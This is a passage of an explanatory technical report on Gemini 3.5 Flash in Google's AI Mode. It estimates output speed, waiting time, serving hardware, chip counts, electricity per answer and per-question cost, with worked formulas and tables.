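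At 204 tokens per second, 3.5 Flash would have been about three times as fast as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, assuming their speeds hadn't changed. Google could still reach the original speed with newer models, since Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.7 Flash vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B* lists Gemini 3.7 Flash at 281 tokens per second.

Measured speed also depends on the test method. According to Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, the headline speed in May was the median over the previous 72 hours for prompts of about 10,000 tokens. A test with shorter prompts, or on a single afternoon, could easily give a different result. The company runs its tests from a Google data center region in the United States, which may favor some providers in measurements of how soon a response starts.

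On 3 November 2026, Artificial Analysis changed its definition of output speed. It used to start timing when the first piece of the response arrived, and it now starts when the tester sends the request. A model that takes 0.84 seconds to respond and then writes 500 tokens at 209 per second has a speed of 209 under the old definition and 154 under the new one. Speeds published before that date therefore aren't comparable with those published after it.

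### From output speed to waiting time

Someone using AI Mode cares about the wait, which output speed only partly determines. A simple formula for one answer is:

waiting time = search and reading time + (thinking tokens + answer tokens) / output speed

The table gives the time needed to generate an answer to the question about three towns, assuming 1,000 thinking tokens and 500 answer tokens. It excludes search and reading time. The speed for Gemini 3 Flash is calculated from Artificial Analysis' statement that 3.5 Flash was about 70% faster.

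| Output speed | Example | Thinking | Answer | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 280 | 3.5 Flash at launch | 3.6 s | 1.8 s | 5.4 s |
| 204 | 3.5 Flash later | 4.9 s | 2.5 s | 7.4 s |
| 165 | Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1 s | 3.0 s | 9.1 s |
| 70 | GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 | 14.3 s | 7.1 s | 21.4 s |

The gap between 5.4 and 21.4 seconds is large enough to decide whether people put up with a search feature. But AI Mode's previous default was Gemini 3 Flash, so the switch would have saved users only about 4 seconds on this question, or less than 2 at the later speed. The higher speed probably shortened the wait, because Artificial Analysis found that the two models used almost the same number of output tokens on its tests (73 million for 3.5 Flash and 72 million for 3 Flash).

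Searching and reading take the same time however fast the model writes. If they add 2 seconds, the totals for the fastest and slowest rows become 7.4 and 23.4 seconds, so a model that writes four times as fast makes the user wait about a third as long.

Speed also matters more for the tokens people don't see. The written answer is about 375 words, which takes most people at least a minute to read, and the model would finish writing it in 7 seconds even at 70 tokens per second. But people have to wait while the model generates thinking tokens or the code for an interactive tool. The 2,000-token program from the earlier example would take 7 seconds at 280 tokens per second and 29 seconds at 70.

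### How can a fast model still be slow?

Dataconomy's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, a page of figures from Artificial Analysis, lists a time to first token of 18.55 seconds, compared with a median of 2.70 seconds for similarly priced reasoning models. Elsewhere, the page gives the model's time as 14.17 seconds. Although Google promoted the model for its speed, Dataconomy says it is not ideal for "users requiring extremely fast response times."

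Most of the delay is thinking. Artificial Analysis later measured the model at three thinking levels:

| Thinking level | Output speed | Time to first token | Time to finish 500 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 219 | 16.90 s | 19.19 s |
| Medium | 214 | 13.60 s | 15.94 s |
| Minimal | 209 | 0.84 s | 3.24 s |

Output speed is almost identical at the minimal and high thinking levels, but the first token arrives 20 times sooner at minimal. If the model thinks as fast as it writes, the 16-second difference corresponds to about 3,500 thinking tokens. By the same calculation, the 18.55-second wait at launch corresponds to about 5,000.

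The comparison with the 2.70-second median may be unfair to 3.5 Flash. Some reasoning models send their thinking tokens to the developer as they produce them, and for those models the measurement stops at the first thinking token. For 3.5 Flash, the time to first token is the same as the time to first answer token, which suggests that the measurement includes its thinking time. Comparing the time to first answer token for every model would be fairer.

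Gemini 3.5 Flash scores lower when it does less thinking. On version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis lists scores of 52 at high, 47 at medium and 36 at minimal, though it marks some scores on the page as estimates. Waiting 17 seconds for every answer would be too long in a search engine, so AI Mode presumably uses little or no thinking for simple questions, but Google hasn't disclosed its setting.

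In July, Artificial Analysis put the average time per task on its index at 2.7 minutes for 3.5 Flash and 1.3 minutes for Gemini 3.6 Flash. According to its *Benchmarking Methodology*, the company calculates these figures by dividing the number of tokens per task by the model's output speed, so they leave out the time that tools take to run.

3.6 Flash took less time because it used fewer tokens and generated them faster. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* reports a 17% reduction in output tokens on the index. That alone would have cut the time from 2.7 minutes to about 2.2, so most of the improvement must have come from speed. Artificial Analysis measured 3.6 Flash at 304 tokens per second. Since the time halved, this implies that 3.5 Flash ran at roughly 175 in July, close to the 187 that Artificial Analysis listed later. But it measured the 304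 before the launch. If 3.6 Flash also slowed down once the public could use it, some of the advantage would have disappeared.

Agents also lose time because each step requires a new request. 3.5 Flash averaged 49 turns on GDPval-AA, so a delay of 0.84 seconds before the first token of each turn would add 41 seconds, even without any thinking. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus, the user who complained about unnecessary tool calls, who found the model very fast at producing tokens but "not actually smart enough to be quick about it".

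### Reading the input and writing the answer

A language model processes a request in two phases. It reads the input during prefill, then writes the output, including any thinking tokens, during decode. Epoch AI explains that the model can process input tokens in parallel but has to generate output tokens one at a time.

Prefill is fast because the whole input is available from the start. The chip can load a block of the model's parameters from memory and apply it to thousands of tokens before loading the next block. During decode, the 200th token of the answer depends on the 199th, so the model can't start on it early.

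Epoch AI measured how input length affects the time to first token for four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. With about 100,000 tokens already in the prompt, another 10,000 added 0.07 to 0.22 seconds. If 3.5 Flash is similar, reading the 15,000 input tokens in the example would take about 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. Generating the output, which is a tenth as long, would take about 5 seconds.

It's unclear how much of each web page AI Mode gives the model, but this probably affects speed less than the amount of thinking does. Reading 150,000 tokens would take perhaps 1 to 3 seconds, which is noticeable but less than the time needed to generate a few thousand thinking tokens. Time to first token also includes network delays, queueing and checking for stored results from earlier requests, so a slow start isn't always caused by the model.

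### Why does memory limit the writing speed?

To generate a token, a chip has to move the parameters it needs from memory to its arithmetic circuits. Modern AI chips can do hundreds of operations in the time it takes to read one byte, but each parameter is used in only about two operations per token, so the arithmetic circuits are idle much of the time. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read per second, therefore limits how fast it can generate tokens.

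The chip also has to read the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to process them again. The cache grows with the conversation, so a long input can slow down output generation as well as input processing.

A mixture of experts reduces the data the chip has to read. In the earlier invented example, each token used 16 billion of the model's 202 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter and a bandwidth of 7.4 terabytes per second, reading the active parameters takes about 2 milliseconds, while reading all of them takes about 27. In practice the saving is smaller, because the tokens of different users in a batch need different experts, so the chip may still read most of the experts.

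Engineers can also get more than one token out of each pass through the model. In speculative decoding, a small, fast draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The large model can process these tokens in parallel because, as in prefill, they are already available.

Suppose the answer so far is "Town B has an indoor pool", and the draft model predicts "near", "the" and "beach" as the next words. The large model's predictions match the first two words but have "station" instead of "beach", so the output continues "near the station". One pass of the large model has produced three tokens instead of one. With the right acceptance rule, the output has the same quality as if the large model had written every token.

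If the draft model makes k guesses and each has a probability a of being accepted, the average number of tokens per pass is:

(1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

With three guesses, the formula gives 2.95 tokens per pass at an 80% acceptance rate and 1.88 at 50%. The draft model guesses better when the text is predictable, as in repetitive code, so the same model on the same chip can run at quite different speeds on different tasks. Artificial Analysis gives this as a reason for testing with varied prompts. The formula leaves out the time the draft model needs, and the gain shrinks when a large batch already keeps the arithmetic circuits busy.

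In a related technique called multi-token prediction, engineers train the model to predict several future tokens at once, usually with small additional layers. The model can then supply the guesses without a separate draft model. The additional parts can still be big. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has an optional module for speculative decoding that increases its size from 1.6 to 1.7 trillion parameters.

### What does the measured speed imply about the hardware?

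This rough estimate assumes that Google runs 3.5 Flash on its seventh-generation TPU. The chip has 192 gigabytes of memory and can read 7.4 terabytes per second, so reading all of its memory once takes about 26 milliseconds. That allows about 39 passes per second. At one token per pass, each user would get about 39 tokens per second, and multi-token prediction might triple this to about 115.

Artificial Analysis measured 280 tokens per second at launch, more than twice as many. So the chips probably weren't reading their full memory on every pass, because each pass would then have had to produce about seven tokens, which seems too many. The next table gives the most data each chip could have read per pass.

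| Tokens per pass | Data read per chip at 280 tokens/s | Data read per chip at 204 tokens/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 26 GB | 36 GB |
| 2 | 53 GB | 73 GB |
| 3 | 79 GB | 109 GB |

At three tokens per pass, each chip would have read at most 41% of its memory at launch speed and 57% at the later speed. These are upper limits because chips rarely reach full bandwidth and lose time exchanging data with one another.

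The model could still be large, because Google can divide it among many chips, which all read their own part at the same time. With 30 gigabytes of parameters on each of 64 chips, a model could have almost 2 trillion parameters at one byte each. To reach 280 tokens per second, it would need to produce slightly more than one token per pass, before allowing for communication between the chips and for the key-value cache. The measured speed is compatible with a model of a few hundred billion parameters or one several times larger.

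The weakest part of the calculation is the choice of chip. In his keynote, Pichai also presented TPU 8i, an eighth-generation chip designed for inference, but he didn't say it was responsible for the speed of 3.5 Flash. The model could also run on a mix of chips.

### Which techniques has Google confirmed?

| Technique | How it reduces the wait | Status for 3.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixture of experts | Less computation per token | Confirmed through the earlier models' cards |
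| Thinking levels | Fewer tokens before the answer | Confirmed |
| Caching of repeated input | Less reading | Confirmed for developers |
| Speculative decoding | Several tokens per pass | Not confirmed |
| Multi-token prediction | Several tokens per pass | Not confirmed |
| Lower-precision parameters | Less data to read | Not confirmed |

Google DeepMind's model card describes the thinking levels as a way to control "the mix of quality, cost and latency", but they don't make the model write faster. Google also uses caching, and its price list includes a 90% discount for developers on input tokens that it has already processed and stored.

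Google very likely uses some form of speculative decoding or multi-token prediction, because both techniques are well known and the measured speed is hard to explain without one of them if the chips' memory is reasonably full. However, the launch post and the keynote don't mention either technique.

On 10 June 2026, Google released a separate model, DiffusionGemma, which generates whole blocks of text in parallel rather than one token at a time. It reaches up to 1,000 tokens per second on Nvidia chips, according to *Google's New AI Model Hits 1,000 Tokens Per Second On Nvidia GPUs* (2026). There is no sign that 3.5 Flash generates text this way.

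Google also hasn't disclosed how it sped up the 12-times version in Antigravity. Smaller batches or better speculative decoding would fit its claim of equivalent quality, since neither needs to change what the model writes. Smaller batches would make each answer more expensive to produce, which could explain why Google offered this version in a coding tool first.

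## What does it take to serve such a model at search scale?

If people asked AI Mode about a billion questions a day, Google probably needed tens of thousands of AI chips to answer them with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each answer would use roughly one watt-hour of electricity. Both figures are rough because Google hasn't disclosed the model's size, the number of questions or the chips it uses.

A billion questions a day is about 11,600 per second. With the earlier budget of 15,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens per question, the model would process 15 trillion input tokens and generate 1.5 trillion output tokens a day, or about 17 million output tokens per second. At 280 tokens per second for each user, it would be generating about 62,000 answers at any moment, or about 85,000 at the later speed of 204.

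### Is a billion questions a day realistic?

Google hasn't given a daily count of AI Mode searches, but multiplying two published figures gives close to a billion. Goodwin (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* that AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in October 2026 in a dataset from the web analytics company Similarweb. Think with Google, the company's site for advertisers, puts all searches at over five trillion a year, or about 13.7 billion a day, and 6.8% of that is 0.93 billion.

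The close match is partly luck. Similarweb's sample may not represent every country and device, and the two companies may count follow-up questions differently. AI Mode was also growing quickly, so the true number was probably lower in May than in October. The number of chips needed is proportional to the number of questions, so assuming half a billion questions instead would halve the results below.

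### Why chips work on many answers at once

Memory limits the writing speed, so a chip that wrote one answer at a time would waste most of its computing capacity. With batching, the chip reads the parameters once and uses them to write the next token of many answers. A new question can join the batch as soon as another answer finishes, so someone asking about museum hours doesn't have to wait for the family's comparison of three towns.

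The answers share the parameters, but each one has its own key-value cache, the stored results for all its earlier tokens. The number of bytes the cache needs for each token is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value for each token. Later tokens use the key to judge how relevant the token is, and the value holds the information they take from it. Suppose the invented model from earlier, with 202 billion parameters, has 50 layers and 4 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, with each number stored in one byte. Each token then takes 51,200 bytes, and the 15,000 input tokens take 0.77 gigabytes. A context of a million tokens would take 51 gigabytes, more than a quarter of the memory of Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU.

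Eight Ironwood chips could hold this model between them and read 59 terabytes per second. For each new token, they have to read all the parameters and every user's cache:

time per token = (202 GB + answers × 0.77 GB) / 59 TB per second

| Answers in progress | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 212 | 21,200 |
| 200 | 166 | 33,300 |
| 400 | 116 | 46,500 |
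| 800 | 73 | 58,000 |
| 1,600 | 41 | 66,200 |

Serving 800 answers at once instead of 100 multiplies total output speed by 2.7, but cuts each user's speed by two thirds. The gains shrink because each additional answer adds a cache to read, and at 800 answers the chips spend three quarters of their time reading caches. Real chips would do worse, since the table assumes perfect memory reads and no delays between chips. Speculative decoding could make up some of the loss.

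Measurements on real chips show an even steeper trade-off. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, tested Ironwood on Qwen3.5, an open Chinese model with 397 billion parameters, using prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. When each user got 20 tokens per second, a chip processed 9,364 tokens per second, counting input and output. Their cost figures imply that this fell to about 1,860 when each user got 100. At that rate, making each answer five times as fast would take about five times as many chips for the same total throughput.

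The cheaper setting would be too slow for a search engine. Users waited 5.4 seconds on average for the first token, and at 20 tokens per second the full answer would take almost another minute. Google showed a similar tradeoff for its own chips at the engineering conference Hot Chips, with the price of inference rising quickly as the delay gets shorter, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

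### How much memory do the conversations need?

The caches for 62,000 answers would take only about 48 terabytes, the full memory of roughly 250 Ironwood chips. If Google kept each cache for ten minutes after the answer was finished, in case the user asked a follow-up, it would have to store 6.9 million of them. They would take 5.3 petabytes and fill almost 28,000 chips.

Google could move idle caches to the ordinary memory of the computers that host the chips, which is much cheaper than the chips' own memory. Ibarra and colleagues describe Google software that does this. They also describe plans to support a shared pool from which a chip can fetch a cache held on another server. Google could instead delete the cache and have the model process the conversation again if the user comes back.

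A model's design makes a big difference to how much memory each conversation takes. In some of Qwen3.5's layers, 32 attention heads share 2 key-value heads, so the cache is a sixteenth of the size it would be if each head had its own. Its other layers keep a fixed amount of data per conversation, however long the conversation gets. Google hasn't disclosed whether 3.5 Flash uses a similar design.

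Running out of cache space also makes requests wait longer, even when the chips have spare arithmetic capacity. In one test Ibarra and colleagues report, engineers doubled the usable space by rearranging the cache to avoid padding. With 128 requests in progress, total throughput rose by 16.5%, and the median wait for the first token fell by 95% because requests no longer had to queue for memory.

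### Reusing text the model has already read

If two prompts begin with the same text, prefix caching lets the system reuse the cache for that part instead of processing that text again. The reuse stops at the first difference, because the stored results for each token depend on everything before it. When two people ask the same question, the system could reuse the cached results for the retrieved pages only if AI Mode gave the model the same pages in the same order, ahead of any personal information.

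Sharing Google's instructions to the model, the most obvious candidate, would save little. In the example about three towns, the question and instructions together make up 500 of the 15,000 input tokens, so sharing the instructions would save at most about 3%.

Reuse saves much more on follow-up questions. Suppose the parent asks five questions in a row, each one adds 15,000 tokens of new material, and AI Mode keeps everything in the context. Without reuse, the model would process 225,000 tokens in total, because it would process the earlier pages again for every question. With reuse, it would process only the 75,000 new tokens. If AI Mode drops old pages between questions to keep the prompt short, reuse saves less.

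Conversations have been getting longer, which makes this more valuable. Google's *AI Mode U.S. Insights* reports that follow-up questions in the United States grew by more than 40% a month on average. Goodwin reports that the average number of prompts per session more than doubled after January 2026.

### Separate machines for reading and writing

Reading prompts (prefill) and writing answers (decode) interfere with each other when they run on the same machine. An Ironwood chip has a peak speed of about 4.6 quadrillion operations per second at 8-bit precision. At 30% of that peak, the eight chips in the example would need about 43 milliseconds to read a 15,000-token prompt. If they stopped writing answers to read the prompt, all 100 answers in progress would pause.

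While the model writes one answer, about 100 new prompts arrive to replace the answers that finish. Processing them pauses the answer about 100 times, for 4.3 seconds in total, so it takes 11.4 seconds instead of 7.1. Engineers can split the prompts into chunks to make the pauses shorter and more frequent, but the chips still do the same amount of work.

The solution is to have one group of machines read the prompt and send the finished cache to a second group, which writes the response. At 50 gigabytes per second, sending 0.77 gigabytes takes about 15 milliseconds, which nobody would notice. Ibarra and colleagues report that Google has served Gemini this way for years.

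Google can also resize each group separately. Giving the model whole web pages instead of extracts would require more machines for reading, while generating an interface with 2,000 tokens of code would require more for writing.

### Handling peaks, and placing machines near users

Google needs enough chips for its busiest hour, when more than the average of 62,000 answers are in progress. Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Search usage reached an all-time high during the football World Cup. If the busiest hour has twice the average traffic, Google needs capacity for about 124,000 answers at once.

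Batching reduces the problem, because doubling the load from 100 answers to 200 in the table above cuts each user's speed by only 22%. Google could therefore let answers slow down a little at busy times rather than turn anyone away. It could also send more questions to a smaller model, or give spare chips other work when fewer people are searching. Google hasn't said which of these it does for AI Mode. It probably didn't have many idle chips, since Pichai told investors in July 2026 that the company was still "supply constrained".

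Distance matters less for AI Mode than for ordinary search. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a round trip to a data center 10,000 kilometers away adds about a tenth of a second. People might notice that delay on an ordinary results page, but they would hardly notice it in an answer that takes 5 seconds to write. Google could send some questions from Europe at midday to chips in America, where it is still early morning.

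Even so, the ten searches should run near a copy of the search index, and a follow-up question should ideally go to the site that still has the conversation's cache. Google hasn't said where it runs AI Mode's model.

### How many chips would AI Mode need?

A rough estimate needs the number of active parameters and the utilization of the chips. At two operations per active parameter for each token, the formula is:

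chips = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second / (peak operations per second × utilization)

Utilization differs greatly between reading and writing, so this estimate calculates them separately and adds the results. It uses Ironwood chips and assumes 30 billion active parameters, 30% utilization for reading and 1% for writing. The 1% is in line with the batching example, where eight chips reach only about 2% with 100 answers in progress, even with perfect memory reads.

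Under these assumptions, reading takes about 7,500 chips and writing about 22,600, for a total of roughly 30,000. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Central value | Range tried | Chips needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active parameters | 30 billion | 10 to 100 billion | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Utilization when writing | 1% | 4% down to 0.25% | 13,000 to 98,000 |
| Input tokens per question | 15,000 | 5,000 to 150,000 | 25,000 to 98,000 |
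| Output tokens per question | 1,500 | 500 to 4,500 | 15,000 to 75,000 |
| Utilization when reading | 30% | 60% down to 15% | 26,000 to 38,000 |

The estimated number of chips depends most on the number of active parameters, followed by utilization when writing. That utilization depends largely on how fast Google wants each answer to be, so the company can use fewer chips for AI Mode by making people wait longer. Utilization when reading hardly affects the estimate. Combining the best values for all three gives about 3,000 chips, and combining the worst gives about 350,000, but reaching either extreme would require all three assumptions to be wrong in the same direction.

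The Qwen3.5 tests provide a check on the central estimate of 30,000 chips. AI Mode's 16.5 trillion tokens a day come to 191 million per second, and the ratio of input to output is similar to the one in the tests. At the measured rates, AI Mode would need about 20,000 chips if each user got 20 tokens per second, and about 103,000 if each got 100. Qwen3.5 uses about 17 billion parameters per token, and for a model of that size, the formula with the central utilization figures gives only 17,000 chips. That is fewer than the tests imply at either speed, so the central estimate may well be too low.

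On the other hand, the software in those tests didn't yet use speculative decoding or separate machines for reading prompts and writing answers. Google's internal software for Gemini should be considerably better. An average of 20,000 to 100,000 busy chips seems reasonable, with more installed for peak traffic. If Flash-Lite answered a large share of the questions, the total would be lower.

Even 100,000 chips wouldn't be extraordinary for Google. One Ironwood pod can connect 9,216 chips on a shared high-speed network. Ibarra and colleagues write that the AI company Anthropic alone has committed to over a million chips.

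### Does the estimate fit Google's token totals?

At I/O in May 2026, Pichai said that Google was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, up from about 480 trillion a year earlier. He said the total included about 19 billion tokens per minute through the APIs that developers use to access Google's models, and more than three trillion a day through the company's internal developer tools.

| Use | Trillion tokens per month | Share of total |
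| --- | --- | --- |
| Model APIs | 821 | 26% |
| Google's internal developer tools | 90 | 3% |
| AI Mode, estimated | 495 | 15% |
| Everything else | 1,794 | 56% |
| Total | 3,200 | 100% |

The estimate for AI Mode fits comfortably. "Everything else" must also include AI Overviews, with over 2.5 billion monthly users, the Gemini app, with over 900 million, and features in Gmail, Maps and other products. The categories might overlap a little, since some internal tools may use the same APIs.

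At 150,000 input tokens per question, the earlier figure for whole pages, a billion questions a day would use 4.5 quadrillion tokens a month, more than Google processed in all its products together. Even if AI Mode had used all the tokens not used by the APIs and internal tools, it could have averaged only about 76,000 per question at that volume. So either AI Mode usually gave the model much less than 150,000 tokens of text per question, or it received far fewer than a billion questions a day. This assumes that Google includes reused input in its token count.

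*Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's APIs were processing nearly 32 billion tokens per minute for developers by the third quarter. That is an increase of about 560 trillion tokens a month since May, slightly more than the estimated total for AI Mode. Search had to share Google's chips with this growing business, which helps explain why supply was short.

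### The TPU 8i, and which chips run the model

Google announced its eighth generation of TPUs in April 2026, a month before it released 3.5 Flash. For the first time, it designed one chip, the TPU 8t, mainly for training and another, the TPU 8i, mainly for inference. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives the specifications of both. The table compares the 8i with Ironwood.

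| Feature | Ironwood | TPU 8i |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main memory | 192 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 7.4 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
| Memory on the chip itself | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Lowest precision with direct hardware support | 8-bit | 4-bit |
| Most steps between two of about 1,000 chips | 16 | 7 |

TPU 8i has only 16% more memory bandwidth than Ironwood, a small gain for a chip whose main job is limited by memory. Its 4-bit support probably matters more, because storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the parameter data the chip has to read. In the batching example with 100 answers, eight TPU 8i chips could write 387 tokens per second for each user with only the parameters in 4 bits, compared with 212 on Ironwood. Lower precision can make answers worse, though, and Ibarra and colleagues note a loss of quality when Nvidia chips run models in 4 bits instead of 8.

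The shorter network paths help with mixture-of-experts models, because a token may need experts stored on different chips. In Ironwood's network, each chip connects to six neighbors, so data may have to pass through many chips. The 8i's network, Boardfly, connects small groups of chips directly and then links the groups. A separate unit on the chip combines results from different cores, which Google says reduces the delay in this step by up to five times.

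Google also tripled the on-chip memory, which is much faster than main memory. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google sized it for the key-value caches of reasoning models "at production scale". In the invented example, one answer's cache is 768 megabytes, so one chip's on-chip memory could hold only half of it. The 1,024 active chips in a full pod could together hold 512 such caches in on-chip memory. A model with a more compact cache would benefit far more.

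Google hasn't disclosed which chips serve Gemini 3.5 Flash. In May 2026, they were most likely Ironwood, perhaps with some older chips. In April, Vahdat described the eighth generation as "coming soon" and promised general availability later in the year. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, an undated product page, also lists the 8i as coming soon, along with an 8i Max with twice the computing power and memory bandwidth.

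Google could have used the 8i in its own products before selling access to it. When Pichai presented the chip at I/O, he said that 27 years of work on Search had taught Google "that latency matters". In July, he credited "engineering and hardware optimizations" with bringing the cost of an AI Mode response to its lowest level since launch. The hardware optimizations could be the 8i, or more Ironwood chips replacing older ones.

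### How much electricity does an answer use?

The chip estimate gives an energy estimate if we assume each busy chip draws 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of the host computer, network and cooling.

| Busy chips on average | Power | Energy per answer | Energy per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 24 MW | 0.6 Wh | 0.2 TWh |
| 30,000 | 36 MW | 0.9 Wh | 0.3 TWh |
| 100,000 | 120 MW | 2.9 Wh | 1.1 TWh |

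In the middle row, one answer uses as much electricity as a 10-watt light bulb does in about five minutes. The whole service uses about as much as 30,000 American homes. The figures leave out idle machines kept for peak demand, which would raise them, but 1.2 kilowatts may be too high for chips that spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

The best-known official estimate is much lower. In August 2025, Google estimated that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. The AI chips used 58% of this, and the rest went to ordinary processors and memory, idle machines, and overhead such as cooling. Google also reported that the energy for a median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, so the 0.24 figure may have been out of date by the time 3.5 Flash launched.

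A few very demanding prompts can push average energy use far above the median. The family's question about three towns is more difficult than most, so using its budget for every question probably makes the estimate too high. Under the same assumptions, a simple question with 1,500 input tokens and 100 output tokens would use only about 0.07 watt-hours. If most questions are like that, AI Mode's median could easily be below 0.24 watt-hours.

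The table doesn't include the searches AI Mode runs. In 2009, Google estimated that an ordinary search used 0.3 watt-hours. Vahdat writes that the company's data centers now deliver six times as much computing power per unit of electricity as they did five years ago. Dividing the 2009 figure by six gives 0.05 watt-hours per search, or 0.5 for all ten. The real number is probably lower, since hardware also improved between 2009 and 2021, but the searches' energy use may not be negligible compared with the model's.

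Newer chips should reduce the energy further. Google claims that the TPU 8i delivers up to twice the performance per watt of Ironwood, which would bring the central estimate down from about 0.9 to 0.4 watt-hours per answer. Vahdat describes power and chip supply as binding constraints in data centers. At a site that can't get more electricity, halving the energy per answer would let Google serve twice as many people.

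## What does the model cost to run in Search, and who pays?

At the prices Google charges developers, answering the earlier question about three towns with Gemini 3.5 Flash costs about 3.6 cents, three times as much as with Gemini 3 Flash. Google's own cost is probably below one cent. The default model is free to use, so the money comes mainly from Search advertising. AI Mode earns less per question than ordinary Search.

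### Why the list price is not Google's cost

Google charges developers $1.50 per million input tokens and $9 per million output tokens for 3.5 Flash, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. Thinking tokens count as output. Gemini 3 Flash launched at $0.50 and $3, and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $2 and $12.

These prices have to cover training, staff and profit as well as the chips. They also depend on how long the customer is willing to wait. Per token, developers who accept a delay pay half the standard price for 3.5 Flash, and those who want priority pay 1.8 times the standard price. Some of that gap reflects a difference in Google's costs, since it can process delayed requests when its chips are less busy.

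Google's own statements are the best evidence that price and cost moved separately. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Pichai said Google had cut the cost of "core AI responses" by more than 30% since moving AI Overviews and AI Mode to Gemini 3. In July, he reported a record-low cost of AI Mode responses for the second quarter, when Google switched to a model with triple the list price.

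Gemini 3.5 Flash was the default for 43 of that quarter's 91 days. If the cost of a response had tripled along with the price, the quarterly average would have almost doubled, and Google would have needed large savings elsewhere to reach a record low. But Pichai gave no dollar figure, and the low point could have come in April or early May, before the switch.

### Can it cost both less than half and 75% more?

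At I/O, Pichai said 3.5 Flash offered frontier-level performance for "less than half the price", and sometimes only a third, according to Constellation Research's *Google launches Gemini 3.5 Flash, eyes token cost, performance balance*. He told companies that had already used up their annual token budgets by May that they could save a lot by mixing Flash with other models.

Artificial Analysis found that running its Intelligence Index on 3.5 Flash cost $1,552, 5.5 times as much as on Gemini 3 Flash and 75% more than on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those ratios imply costs of about $282 for 3 Flash and $887 for 3.1 Pro.

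Both can be right, because the cost of a task is:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

According to the published token counts, the two Flash models generated almost the same amount of output, so the rest of each bill must be for input.

| Part of the bill | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output | $216 | $657 | 3 times |
| Input | $66 | $895 | 14 times |
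| Total | $282 | $1,552 | 5.5 times |

The input price only tripled, so 3.5 Flash must have processed about 4.5 times as much text, assuming a similar share of it was cached. The Decoder attributes this to the model taking more turns on agent tasks. In a simple agent, the model receives the whole history again at every turn. If each turn adds one unit of text, a task with n turns requires n(n + 1)/2 units of input. On GDPval-AA, 3.1 Pro averaged 23 turns, which gives 276 units, while 3.5 Flash averaged 49, which gives 1,225, or 4.4 times as many. With a 90% discount on cached input, the cost ratio falls to about 3.4, still far more than the 2.1-fold difference in turns.

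Gemini 3.5 Flash costs 25% less per token than 3.1 Pro for both input and output. Its total cost was 75% higher, so it must have used about 2.3 times as many tokens, weighted by price.

Whether Google's claim holds depends on which model 3.5 Flash is compared with. Pichai was comparing it with frontier models in general, while the 75% figure compares it with another Google model. If a rival charges three times as much per token, 3.5 Flash costs less than half as much on any task where it uses less than 1.5 times as many tokens. Rivals had also become more expensive than their predecessors, with effective increases of 30 to 40% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 to 90% for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder.

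The claim is therefore plausible for short tasks, but developers can't rely on it for long agent tasks unless they measure the tokens used. It was also of little use to existing Flash customers, who would pay at least three times as much for the same number of tokens. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* concludes that the Flash name no longer implies a clear cost advantage for agent workloads.

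An ordinary AI Mode answer is closer to a short task. It probably needs few turns, so the input doesn't build up as it does in a longer task, and 3.5 Flash should be cheaper than 3.1 Pro for these answers.

### Pricing the question about three towns

The earlier budget for this question was 15,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens. At list prices, this gives:

| Model | Input | Output | Total per question | A billion questions a day, for a year |
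| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.75¢ | 0.45¢ | 1.2¢ | $4.4 billion |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.25¢ | 1.35¢ | 3.6¢ | $13.1 billion |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.00¢ | 1.80¢ | 4.8¢ | $17.5 billion |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.45¢ | 0.38¢ | 0.8¢ | $3.0 billion |

At that volume, each cent per question adds $3.65 billion a year.

The table doesn't include the price of the ten searches. A developer who had Google run them would pay $14 per 1,000 searches after a free monthly allowance, or 14 cents for this question. Google doesn't charge for the retrieved text in that case, so the tokens would cost only about 1.4 cents and the total would be around 15 cents. The search price probably reflects the value of access to Google's index more than the cost of running a search.

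### What brings the cost down?

Caching matters most for follow-up questions, because the model processes the earlier text again with each one. The earlier five-question conversation adds up to 225,000 input tokens, and at full price it costs 40.5 cents, including output. If 150,000 of those tokens come from the cache at a tenth of the price and only the 75,000 new ones are charged in full, the conversation costs 20.3 cents, or half as much.

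Routing could save as much or almost nothing, depending on how Search splits questions among the models. In the invented split from earlier that sent 60% of questions to Flash-Lite, 35% to 3.5 Flash and 5% to a larger model, the average cost per question falls from 3.6 to 2.0 cents if the larger model is 3.1 Pro. In the other invented split, which sent 94% of questions to 3.5 Flash, it falls only to 3.5 cents.

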